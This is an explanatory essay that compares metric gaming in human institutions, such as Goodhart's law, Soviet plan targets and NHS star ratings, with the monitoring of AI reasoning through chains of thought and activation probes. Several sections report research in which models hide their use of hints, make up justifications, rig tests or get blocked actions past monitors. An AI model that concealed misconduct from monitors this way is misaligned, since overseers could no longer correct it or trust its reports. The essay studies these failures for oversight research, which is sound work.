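# What metric gaming and imposed legibility in human institutions teach about AI transparency

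## What can overseers read in an AI system, and what would it mean for it to decouple?

AI transparency means trying to learn what an AI system is doing by examining its inner workings as well as its results. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. They also use small classifiers to detect warning signs in the numbers it computes internally. Depending on what they find, they may stop a task, call in a human reviewer or hold back a release.

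Human institutions have done much the same for far longer. School systems act on test scores, tax offices on account books, and governments on maps and registers. In some well-documented cases, the measure stopped tracking what it stood for once people had reason to care about the result. Metric gaming means improving a measured result without improving what it stands for. Whether readings from AI systems can fail in the same way depends first on what those readings are.

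### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. Given a hard mathematics problem, it first writes out its working, which can run to many pages and include false starts and checks. This text is called the chain of thought. The model then gives its answer or, if it is working as an agent, takes an action such as running a program or sending a message.

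A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help it work out an answer. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves up through a stack of layers as the model computes each token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. The model can return a result from the upper layers to the bottom of the stack only by writing it down as a token and reading it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory, and gives two reasons why a reader might learn something from it. The model has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks, and it tends to do so on easier ones even when it doesn't have to.

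The argument from necessity still holds for longer problems, but it covers fewer problems than before because models can now solve harder ones without written working. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model in the test had reached about six minutes.

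Overseers can also look beneath the text at the activations, the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes each token. These are hard for a person to interpret directly, so researchers use probes. They collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probe can then score new inputs for deception. Its accuracy depends on the examples used to fit it, and a probe fitted to one kind of deception may miss another. Companies already use probes in practice. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an OpenAI monitoring system that has activation probes as its bottom layer, with a model-based reviewer, automated investigators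 and human responders above them.

Both the chain of thought and a probe's output are readable states, meaning parts of the system's processing that an overseer can read as a report of what the system is doing. The underlying computation is the processing that produces the answer or action, and much of it is never written out.

Training ultimately shapes both, and for reasoning models this means reinforcement learning in particular. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader usually checks only the end result, such as whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests. It doesn't score the chain of thought, but any reasoning that leads up to a high-scoring answer also becomes more likely. As Korbak and colleagues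 point out, this treats the written reasoning much as training treats activations. Training pushes the reasoning to be useful to the model but, so far, not to look good, so it may contain a plan to cheat that the model would never put in its answer. There is also no reason to expect a full account, because this kind of training doesn't reward completeness.

### Monitors, monitorability and faithfulness

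A monitor is a person or, very often, another AI model that reads a system's reasoning, actions or activations to flag misconduct. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments all run such monitors during training, testing and everyday use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading a system's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor of a strong agent gained more from extra computing time when it could see the agent's chain of thought.

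Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell relevant facts about a system's behaviour from what it can read. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence towards it. Faithfulness, a stricter property, is how far the written reasoning reflects the factors that determined the answer. A model might write that it will rig the tests, rig them, and give a muddled and partly false account of why its code works. Its reasoning is not very faithful, but any monitor would catch the rigging. Evidence of unfaithful reasoning therefore counts against monitoring only to the extent that the reasoning omits what the monitor needs.

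### Decoupling as a loss of information

Decoupling occurs when an overseer can learn less than before from the readable state about the underlying computation or the behaviour it produces. In an example with invented numbers, a model carries out 1,000 tasks and misbehaves in some of them, and a monitor marks each chain of thought as flagged or clean. Overseers then begin to act on the flags. The last two columns of the table show two quite different possible results.

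| | Before overseers act | Afterwards, if the reading decouples | Afterwards, if conduct improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, flagged | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Misconduct, clean reading | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Clean conduct, flagged | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Clean conduct, clean reading | 880 | 880 | 955 |
| Total flags | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Clean readings that go with clean conduct | 97.8% | 91.7% | 99.5% |
| Misconduct that the monitor flags | 80% | 20% | 80% |
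| Uncertainty about conduct that the reading removes | 55% | 7% | 50% |

Flags fall from 100 to 40 in both cases. An overseer who sees only the flags will report the same success in both, even though in one the model misbehaves as often as before. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out how the model behaves without relying on the flags.

The 91.7% figure also makes the clean reading seem more informative than it is. In the decoupled case the model behaves well in 900 of 1,000 tasks, so an overseer who read nothing and assumed good conduct would be right 90% of the time, and a clean reading now adds almost no information. The bottom row measures this using information theory, in which entropy is the amount of uncertainty and mutual information is how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives that reduction as a share of the initial uncertainty, because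 a model that rarely misbehaves leaves less to find out and a raw figure would therefore mislead.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use a closely related quantity, I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. It measures how much seeing the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt several times. For each answer, they compare its probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability across all the chains of thought sampled for that prompt. If the two are equal, the chain of thought carried no information about the answer beyond what the prompt provided.

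Mutual information can be high even when a human reader learns nothing, because a model could develop a private code in which harmless-looking phrases reliably precede particular actions. To address this, Anwar and colleagues use a training method that discourages the model from changing what a given chain of thought means. Oversight therefore depends on what information a particular overseer can extract, and a reading can decouple for a weak monitor while a stronger one still learns from it.

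### What overseers do with a reading

The ways overseers act on readings differ greatly in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a system towards a better score.

Investigating a flagged case puts the least pressure on a model's chain of thought. Someone reads the logs and works out what happened, but the model's weights don't change, so its next chain of thought comes out of the same process as its last. A little pressure may remain if the model has information that it is being observed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Compliance rose slightly when the prompt added that someone was monitoring the reasoning.

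Blocking an action also leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes which actions take effect. An agent whose action is blocked will often try another, and if it keeps trying until one goes through, that action will be one the monitor did not flag. Some of the actions that get through will be harmless, but repetition alone, without any learning, will also get some misconduct past the monitor.

Developers can also apply pressure by choosing between models. A developer saves versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may prefer the one with the fewest flags. That choice favours versions that misbehave less, but it equally favours versions whose misconduct shows less, and flag counts cannot separate the two, for the reason the table gives. The pressure is limited, because picking one of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no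 answers. Its effect also depends on what the developer selects for. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training. This selects models by how well a monitor does in tests where the right answer is known, so it favours models whose readings stay informative.

The strongest use of a reading is as a training signal, where it enters the score and every score adjusts the weights. A run that grades 100,000 attempts as flagged or clean can pass up to 100,000 yes-or-no verdicts into the model, while choosing among eight checkpoints conveys at most as much information as three. These are upper limits on the possible pressure and do not predict its effect. Training also accumulates small changes, so a slight shift in wording that happens to avoid a flag can grow over thousands of updates, whereas selection would have to find a model that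 already had it. The fear is that penalties teach models concealment, and OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models.

In practice these uses overlap. Developers who investigate flagged cases often find a flaw in a training task that the model was exploiting, and they fix it. Korbak and colleagues warn that, over several training runs, these fixes can select for exploits that the chain of thought does not reveal. Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. If it rewards final answers for looking good, it may also push the reasoning to look good, since the same weights produce both. An overseer who intends only to investigate may therefore put more pressure on the chain of thought than they realize.

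### How good is the link to start with?

The evidence indicates that overseers' readings of AI systems are useful but imperfect. Decoupling would matter little if the readings were already worthless, and any later decline would be easy to spot if they were perfect.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports experiments on the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. Some hints were bland, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were meant to be troubling, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints were right and some were deliberately wrong. After checking that a model had used the hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it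 in the chain of thought.

Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of troubling hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers thought the models might disclose more if they relied more on their written reasoning, so they trained Claude by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only outcomes. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% in relative terms on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at scores of 28% and 20%.

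A last experiment rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. They learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer in their chain of thought. The reward depended only on the answer, so the models were not penalised for mentioning the hint.

In the table's terms, a monitor looking for hint use in Claude's reasoning would start with a catch rate of about 25%, which is very low. But a hint is very easy to use without writing anything down, since the model can see "A" and answer "A". Anthropic acknowledges that the questions did not require a chain of thought, and that a harder task might force the model to write out its true reasoning. The experiments show that a reader cannot conclude that a factor played no part just because the reasoning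 doesn't mention it. They provide much less evidence about elaborate misconduct that needs planning.

The models are also old by now, but later evidence suggests that newer ones are harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower chain-of-thought monitorability than in earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening in the UK institute's tests of new models, some faster than expected.

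While the hint experiments concern what a chain of thought leaves out, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined whether a reader can tell which of the written steps made a difference. They cut the chain off after each step, let the model finish from that point 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. They classed a step as consequential if adding it moved that proportion by more than ten percentage points, with high statistical confidence.

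Only about 2% of steps qualified in the main test set, which came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, working on mathematics problems. These steps also don't stand out in the text. In one geometry solution, the model's text twice included nearly the same question about whether it had made a mistake. The first instance changed nothing, but the second led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

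Du and colleagues then gave the text to other language models and asked them to rate each step's importance. Because the importance estimates are noisy, they also calculated the best score any judge could expect. The best untrained judge reached about one-ninth of that ceiling on problems from the main collections and one-sixth on a separate set. Judges trained for the task did better, reaching roughly half the ceiling where the solution ended in a wrong answer but only 10 to 20% of it where the answer was right. Some of the success on wrong answers may have been easy to achieve, since wrong solutions often go astray at the last step, where the answer appears.

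One of the paper's tests relates directly to the hints. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a cue suggesting an answer, that fell to 15%. The model still wrote out steps, but in most cases its answer no longer depended on which ones it wrote.

This evidence is limited because the models were small and most of the results come from runs with their extended reasoning mode switched off. Also, as discussed in the study, a step that the model would reproduce on every rerun scores zero, even if the answer logically depends on it. And a monitor looking for sabotage does not need to rank steps, because one sentence announcing the sabotage is enough. The result matters most for finer uses, such as rewarding a model step by step for reasoning that looks important to a judge.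 In that case, legibility, or how easy something is for a particular overseer to read, is a poor guide to what the judge is rewarding.

Both studies describe a starting level, in models whose reasoning the experimenters neither rewarded nor punished. Decoupling is a fall from that level, so neither study demonstrates it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the level will drop as models grow more capable, which would make it harder to identify a fall caused by oversight itself. Institutions have also had informative but imperfect measures that suddenly became important. When an overseer begins to act on such a measure, what determines whether the conduct behind it improves or only the measure does?

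## Why should a measure fail once it is used?

In the mid-1970s, a psychologist and two economists each argued that a relationship in social data may stop holding once someone relies on it. Later writers often treat the three arguments as one, Goodhart's law. But the arguments differ on what fails and why, so they have different implications for readings from AI systems.

### Campbell's two laws

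The psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on methods for judging whether government programmes succeed, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more the number is exposed to "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell vouched for these laws only in the United States, though reports from Soviet factories made him think the problem might be universal.

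His police example shows the difference between the two laws. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which makes the rate less accurate but may leave the policing itself unchanged. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell cites, found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, because each confession raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed many of the confessions were false. This was worse because the pressure to improve the number also changed how the courts punished people.

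Judging work by a number can distort the work even when nobody falsifies the number. Soviet nail factories made large nails when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and small ones when planners judged them by the number of items. The recorded weight could be accurate even if nobody needed the nails.

Campbell rightly called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He came closest to a controlled comparison when he compared Chicago's voting figures with its census. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, and people distrusted the count despite elaborate precautions against fraud. People trusted the census, which had few precautions and, until shortly before he wrote, little political use. Campbell thought they were right to trust it, but he gave no error rates for either count. He also named two indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, the census and the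 cost-of-living index. The cost-of-living index is an awkward case for his laws, because he had already listed it among the numbers that governments regularly used in decisions. Regular use evidently does not ruin every indicator, and his examples cannot show how often it does.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Lucas

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, a total of the money in an economy under some definition. Each bank tended to choose the aggregate that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

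In his own account, republished as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous "throwaway line" based on limited observation. He accepts that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that banks had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, offers some later support. It describes a comparison of developed economies by an economist named Andersen, in which each country's targeted aggregate had a different relationship with the wider economy from the untargeted ones.

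Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used this wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern. The popular version makes a much stronger claim than Goodhart did, because he described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities and it covers every target. Taken literally, it is false. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that training a deep learning model makes a measure the target by definition. If every target became worthless, training would never produce a useful model.

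The American economist Robert Lucas gave a theoretical reason for such failures in a 1976 paper. Governments were using statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the data recorded decisions people had made under the old policies. For instance, households may save most of a tax cut they expect to be temporary but spend one they expect to last. A model fitted to temporary cuts would then mislead a government planning a permanent one.

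The Lucas critique is more hopeful than Goodhart's law, because an economist who knows what people want and what constrains them might be able to calculate how they will respond to a new rule. Goodhart thought that his law contained the core of Lucas's argument but was more general. Authorities that set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation. An AI company that reports flag counts for its own models would have a similar incentive.

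### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that are mixed together in these older claims. In each, a decision-maker has a goal they cannot observe and acts on an observable stand-in, or proxy.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores also means choosing scores that were raised by lucky errors. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores four points above average will be, on average, only two points above average in quality. Goodhart's central banks may have had this problem when they chose the aggregate with the steadiest record, since part of any best record is luck. The proxy still works in this case, because higher scores go with higher quality, but the highest scores overstate that quality.

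The *extremal* variant occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Measured speed would then fail to predict damage in a severe storm, even if it did so reliably in ordinary weather.

In the *causal* variant, the decision-maker's own action breaks the relationship. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may put so many in one area that the windmills slow the wind, and the model's predictions no longer apply.

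The *adversarial* variant involves another party with different aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India in which British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history supposed.

Only the adversarial variant requires someone with aims of their own, so a reading from an AI system could fail in the other ways even if the model is not trying to hide anything. For example, the checkpoint with the fewest flags may have been partly lucky. Testing each checkpoint again on new tasks would reduce the effect of luck. Repeating the measurement would not have helped in the cobra case, because a second count of dead cobras would not have shown where they came from.

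### Effort that moves to the measured task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how an accurate measure can still distort the work it covers. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), they consider an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results, and the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. They were motivated partly by the fear that teachers paid by test scores would neglect whatever the tests left out.

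Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer is happy to spend ten hours a week writing new features and ten hours checking old code. The employer can count features but has no way to measure checking. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be the changes in hours spent on features and on checking, and let the personal cost of those changes be ½*d₁*² + ½*d₂*² + ½*d₁d₂*. The last term makes the tasks compete, because extra hours on one make hours on the other more tiring. The employer now offers a bonus worth 3 for each extra hour's worth of features. The programmer does best when an extra hour on features costs 3 and an extra hour of checking costs nothing:

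*d₁* + ½*d₂* = 3 and *d₂* + ½*d₁* = 0

The solution is *d₁* = 4 and *d₂* = −2. The programmer now spends 14 hours on features and 8 on checking. The feature count is accurate and has risen by 40%. The employer gains overall if an hour of checking is worth less than two hours of feature work, and loses if it is worth more.

Holmström and Milgrom derived a general formula for the best bonus when the employer can measure only the first task:

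bonus = (*B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂*²/*C₂₂*))

*B₁* and *B₂* are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and *C₁₂* describes how much effort on one makes the other harder. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (*σ*²) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*). In the programmer's case *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* is one half, so when checking is worth twice as much as features, the numerator is zero and so is the best bonus, however accurately the employer can count features.

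The sign of *C₁₂* matters as much as its size. If writing features made checking easier, *C₁₂* would be negative, and a bonus for features would increase both. The model therefore predicts neglect of unmeasured work only where doing the measured work makes the unmeasured work harder. Most reinforcement learning scores the answer but not the completeness of the reasoning. Applying the prediction to AI is an inference, but it suggests that completeness would suffer where it gets in the way of a high-scoring answer and could even improve where it helps.

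### Why an observer should underuse a report

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer wants useful work. Other observers may want only an accurate estimate. The designers of a search engine, for example, want to rank websites by quality. Website owners can improve their ranking by adjusting their pages to suit the search engine, and some are better at this than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how heavily such an observer should rely on data that can be manipulated in this way.

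Let *q* be a site's true quality and *g* its owner's gaming ability. In the simplest case the two are independent and each has a variance of 1. Both are deviations from averages that the observer knows, so the observer can already subtract the average amount of gaming. The observer sees a report *x* and estimates quality as *bx*, where *b* is the weight on the report. A higher weight makes it more worthwhile to inflate the report, and owners with more gaming ability inflate it more, so

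*x* = *q* + *bg*

The estimate is then *bq* + *b*²*g*. Subtracting the true quality leaves an error of −(1 − *b*)*q* + *b*²*g*. Since *q* and *g* are independent with variance 1, the average squared error is

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴

An observer who ignores the report sets *b* to 0 and has an error of 1. An observer who collected data before anyone had a reason to game the report would have seen reports that matched quality exactly, and would set *b* to 1. Owners would then start gaming, and the error would again be 1, so trusting the report completely is no better here than ignoring it.

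The observer might then collect new data and refit the weight. When owners respond to a weight *b*, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + *b*²). Starting from 1, the weight would move to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, in ever smaller swings. It settles where *b* = 1/(1 + *b*²), or *b*³ + *b* = 1, which gives about 0.68. The observer then makes the best possible use of the reports it receives, with an error of 0.318.

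It can do better by choosing a weight in advance and keeping to it. The error is smallest, at 0.289, when the weight *b* is about 0.59, the solution to 2*b*³ + *b* = 1. The table splits each total error into the error that would remain under the best reading of the reports and the extra error from using a different weight.

| Weight on the report | Error under the best reading | Extra error from the weight used | Total error |
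|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (commit in advance) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (refit until it settles) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (assume no gaming) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The extra error is smallest at a weight of 0.68, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost no error. Even that slight reduction reduces gaming, which makes the reports more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that some reduction below the settled weight always helps in their model.

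An observer will find it hard to keep to a weight of 0.59, because once owners have adapted to it, the data will support a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the error to 0.258, but only until the owners responded. Competition makes restraint harder. Frankel and Kartik note that a college that gave test scores less weight than the data supported would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so each college tends to use the scores fully and admissions become less accurate overall.

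In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%, but it can matter far more when low-quality owners are the best at gaming. If quality and gaming ability have a nearly perfect negative correlation, and the model's other parameters have suitable values, the settled weight does hardly better than ignoring the reports, while the best committed weight is almost perfectly accurate.

The advice also has limits. If every owner inflated their report by the same amount, the observer could subtract it without losing information. The harm comes from differences in gaming that the observer cannot see. In some standard models of signalling, manipulation takes less effort for people of higher quality, and reports still reveal quality perfectly. The observer may also value the ability to game, as an employer might if the skill that raises a test score is useful at work. With the variances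 used here, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the observer wants to estimate.

OpenAI's commitment not to train directly on its models' reasoning resembles a low weight fixed in advance. The company gives up a use of that reasoning that becomes more tempting as the reasoning proves more informative. The resemblance is only formal, because the owners Frankel and Kartik describe respond to a rule they know about, while training can change a model that has no information about the rule.

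### When strong selection reverses a measure

Relying more heavily on a measure can make it less informative, and under strong enough selection, a higher score can even become a sign of lower quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can give one of three answers to a prompt, A, B or C. The score depends 60% on how acceptable the answer truly is and 40% on an irrelevant feature that answer C has.

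| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary answers, the score correlates strongly with acceptability (about 0.88), because C is rare. But C, the worst answer, has the highest score. Suppose the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four, since A usually beats B. With 100 answers it falls to 0.47, because they usually include C. A developer who tested the score with only a few answers would conclude that generating more was better.

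Experiments produce the same curve. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the best of many candidate outputs. Checking candidates by executing them steadily improved the true result, to a score of 0.83. Choosing with a learned verifier, a model trained to predict which outputs are correct, worked best at around 512 candidates. At 2,048, the true score had fallen to 0.10, although the score the verifier gave had risen. The maximum information the choice could convey rose only from 9 bits to 11, so a small increase in selection pressure separated the verifier's best result from a very poor one.

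Whether a measure weakens or reverses depends largely on how often very large errors occur. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail thins out more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the average quality of the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter, when the score equals quality plus an independent error.

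If quality and error are both normally distributed, the average quality of those selected keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The correlation between score and quality among top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, average quality rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed power law, average quality rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. Along the way, the correlation among top scorers turns negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

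The reversal occurs because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it overshoots on average. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, an error known to exceed some value averages about 1.67 times that value. Suppose that only scores of at least 10 pass. Candidates with a quality of 0 need an error of at least 10, so those who pass score about 16.7 on average. Candidates with a quality of 1 need an error of at least 9, which averages about 15, so those who pass score about 16 on average. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore tend to have the higher scores.

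A high correlation between score and quality gives little protection against this. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, selection can become counterproductive if the chosen fraction is smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is about 14% of candidates. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

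*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches similar results for the training of language models. Stronger optimisation can raise true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent, but when their tails are heavy enough, quality returns to its starting level, because the most likely source of an enormous score is an enormous error on an ordinary answer. Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. The paper proves that this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. A model that earns a mistaken score of 1,000 on one answer in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average by about 10. If such answers were not too rare to begin with, the penalty for this change will be very small.

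Choosing the best of *n* answers limits the damage somewhat. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of tails, the chosen answer's score grows no faster than roughly a power of log *n*. This rules out the most extreme failure, in which the score grows enormously while the model barely changes, but it does not guarantee that quality rises with the score. The learned verifier's collapse at 2,048 candidates is an example.

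Real graders may have lighter tails than the worst cases assume. Reward models are trained to predict human ratings and then used to grade other models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. But both models were small even by 2024 standards, and a light-tailed score does not strictly prove that the error within it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also point out that capping the score prevents their catastrophic case. A monitor that marks each chain of thought as flagged or clean has such a cap. This does not rule out every failure, because the scores for answers A, B and C were also capped and strong selection still picked the worst answer.

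These results mostly assume that error is independent of quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from them that the relative thickness of the tails matters most, while noting that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and find that the outcome also depends on how quality and error are related. When the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, quality still rises under selection, even if they are correlated. But in a case where heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest for the worst candidates, selection drives quality down to its minimum and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates and average quality falls without limit.

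The assumption that errors are independent of behavior is hard to defend for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Such a monitor can wrongly give a clean reading only when the model has misbehaved, because a well-behaved model has no misconduct to miss.

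## When a measure carries consequences, does the conduct change or only the report?

Theory explains how a measure can fail, but not how often people under pressure improve their figures without improving their work. Some of the best evidence comes from England's National Health Service. In 2001 the government began to give each public hospital an annual rating of zero to three stars, and a year later it extended the ratings to ambulance services. A few "key targets", many of them for waiting times, counted most towards the rating. Organisations with three stars received public praise and lighter supervision. Newspapers reported those with no stars as failures, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

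The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments did not use star ratings. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, ask how much of the improvement was real. Much of the data came from the organisations being judged, and nobody audited it systematically.

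### Soviet precedents

Bevan and Hood compare the English system, which they call "targets and terror", with the Soviet planned economy. They draw on earlier economists' accounts of Soviet factories to describe three kinds of gaming.

A ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A factory director who easily beats the plan will face a harder one, and so has a reason to hold output down. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The output figure may be accurate, but the planners can no longer learn from it how much the factory could produce. The health service had the same problem with its cost targets in the 1990s.

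Planners can avoid the ratchet by setting one target for everyone, but this creates a threshold effect. Organisations below the target have a reason to improve, while those above it have a reason to slip back towards it. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of their most serious calls within eight minutes, and they aimed to meet that figure but not to exceed it. Some allegedly met it by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would have left people in rural areas waiting longer.

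Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something that nobody measures, and Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts it. In the Soviet Union, quality usually suffered, and complaints about it lasted from Stalin to Gorbachev. In England, one large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate. The hospital's reported waiting times for new patients could still have been entirely accurate.

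Soviet supervisors tolerated this gaming and sometimes encouraged it, because they were judged on the same output figures. Bevan and Hood raise the possibility that the British government, which wanted to announce shorter waits, also preferred not to look for gaming.

### Who games, and what the controller can tell

How much gaming a target provokes depends partly on the people it applies to, and Bevan and Hood distinguish four types. "Saints" report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and itself suspended the work. "Honest triers" neither volunteer nor disguise their failures. The Bristol Royal Infirmary did not try to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery unit.

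"Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. For example, when family doctors were given a target to see patients within 48 hours, many patients could not book an appointment further ahead. A voter raised the target with Tony Blair, then prime minister, during the 2005 election campaign. "Rational maniacs" do not share the government's aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. An example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients and appeared able to stop when he had reason to think he was under suspicion.

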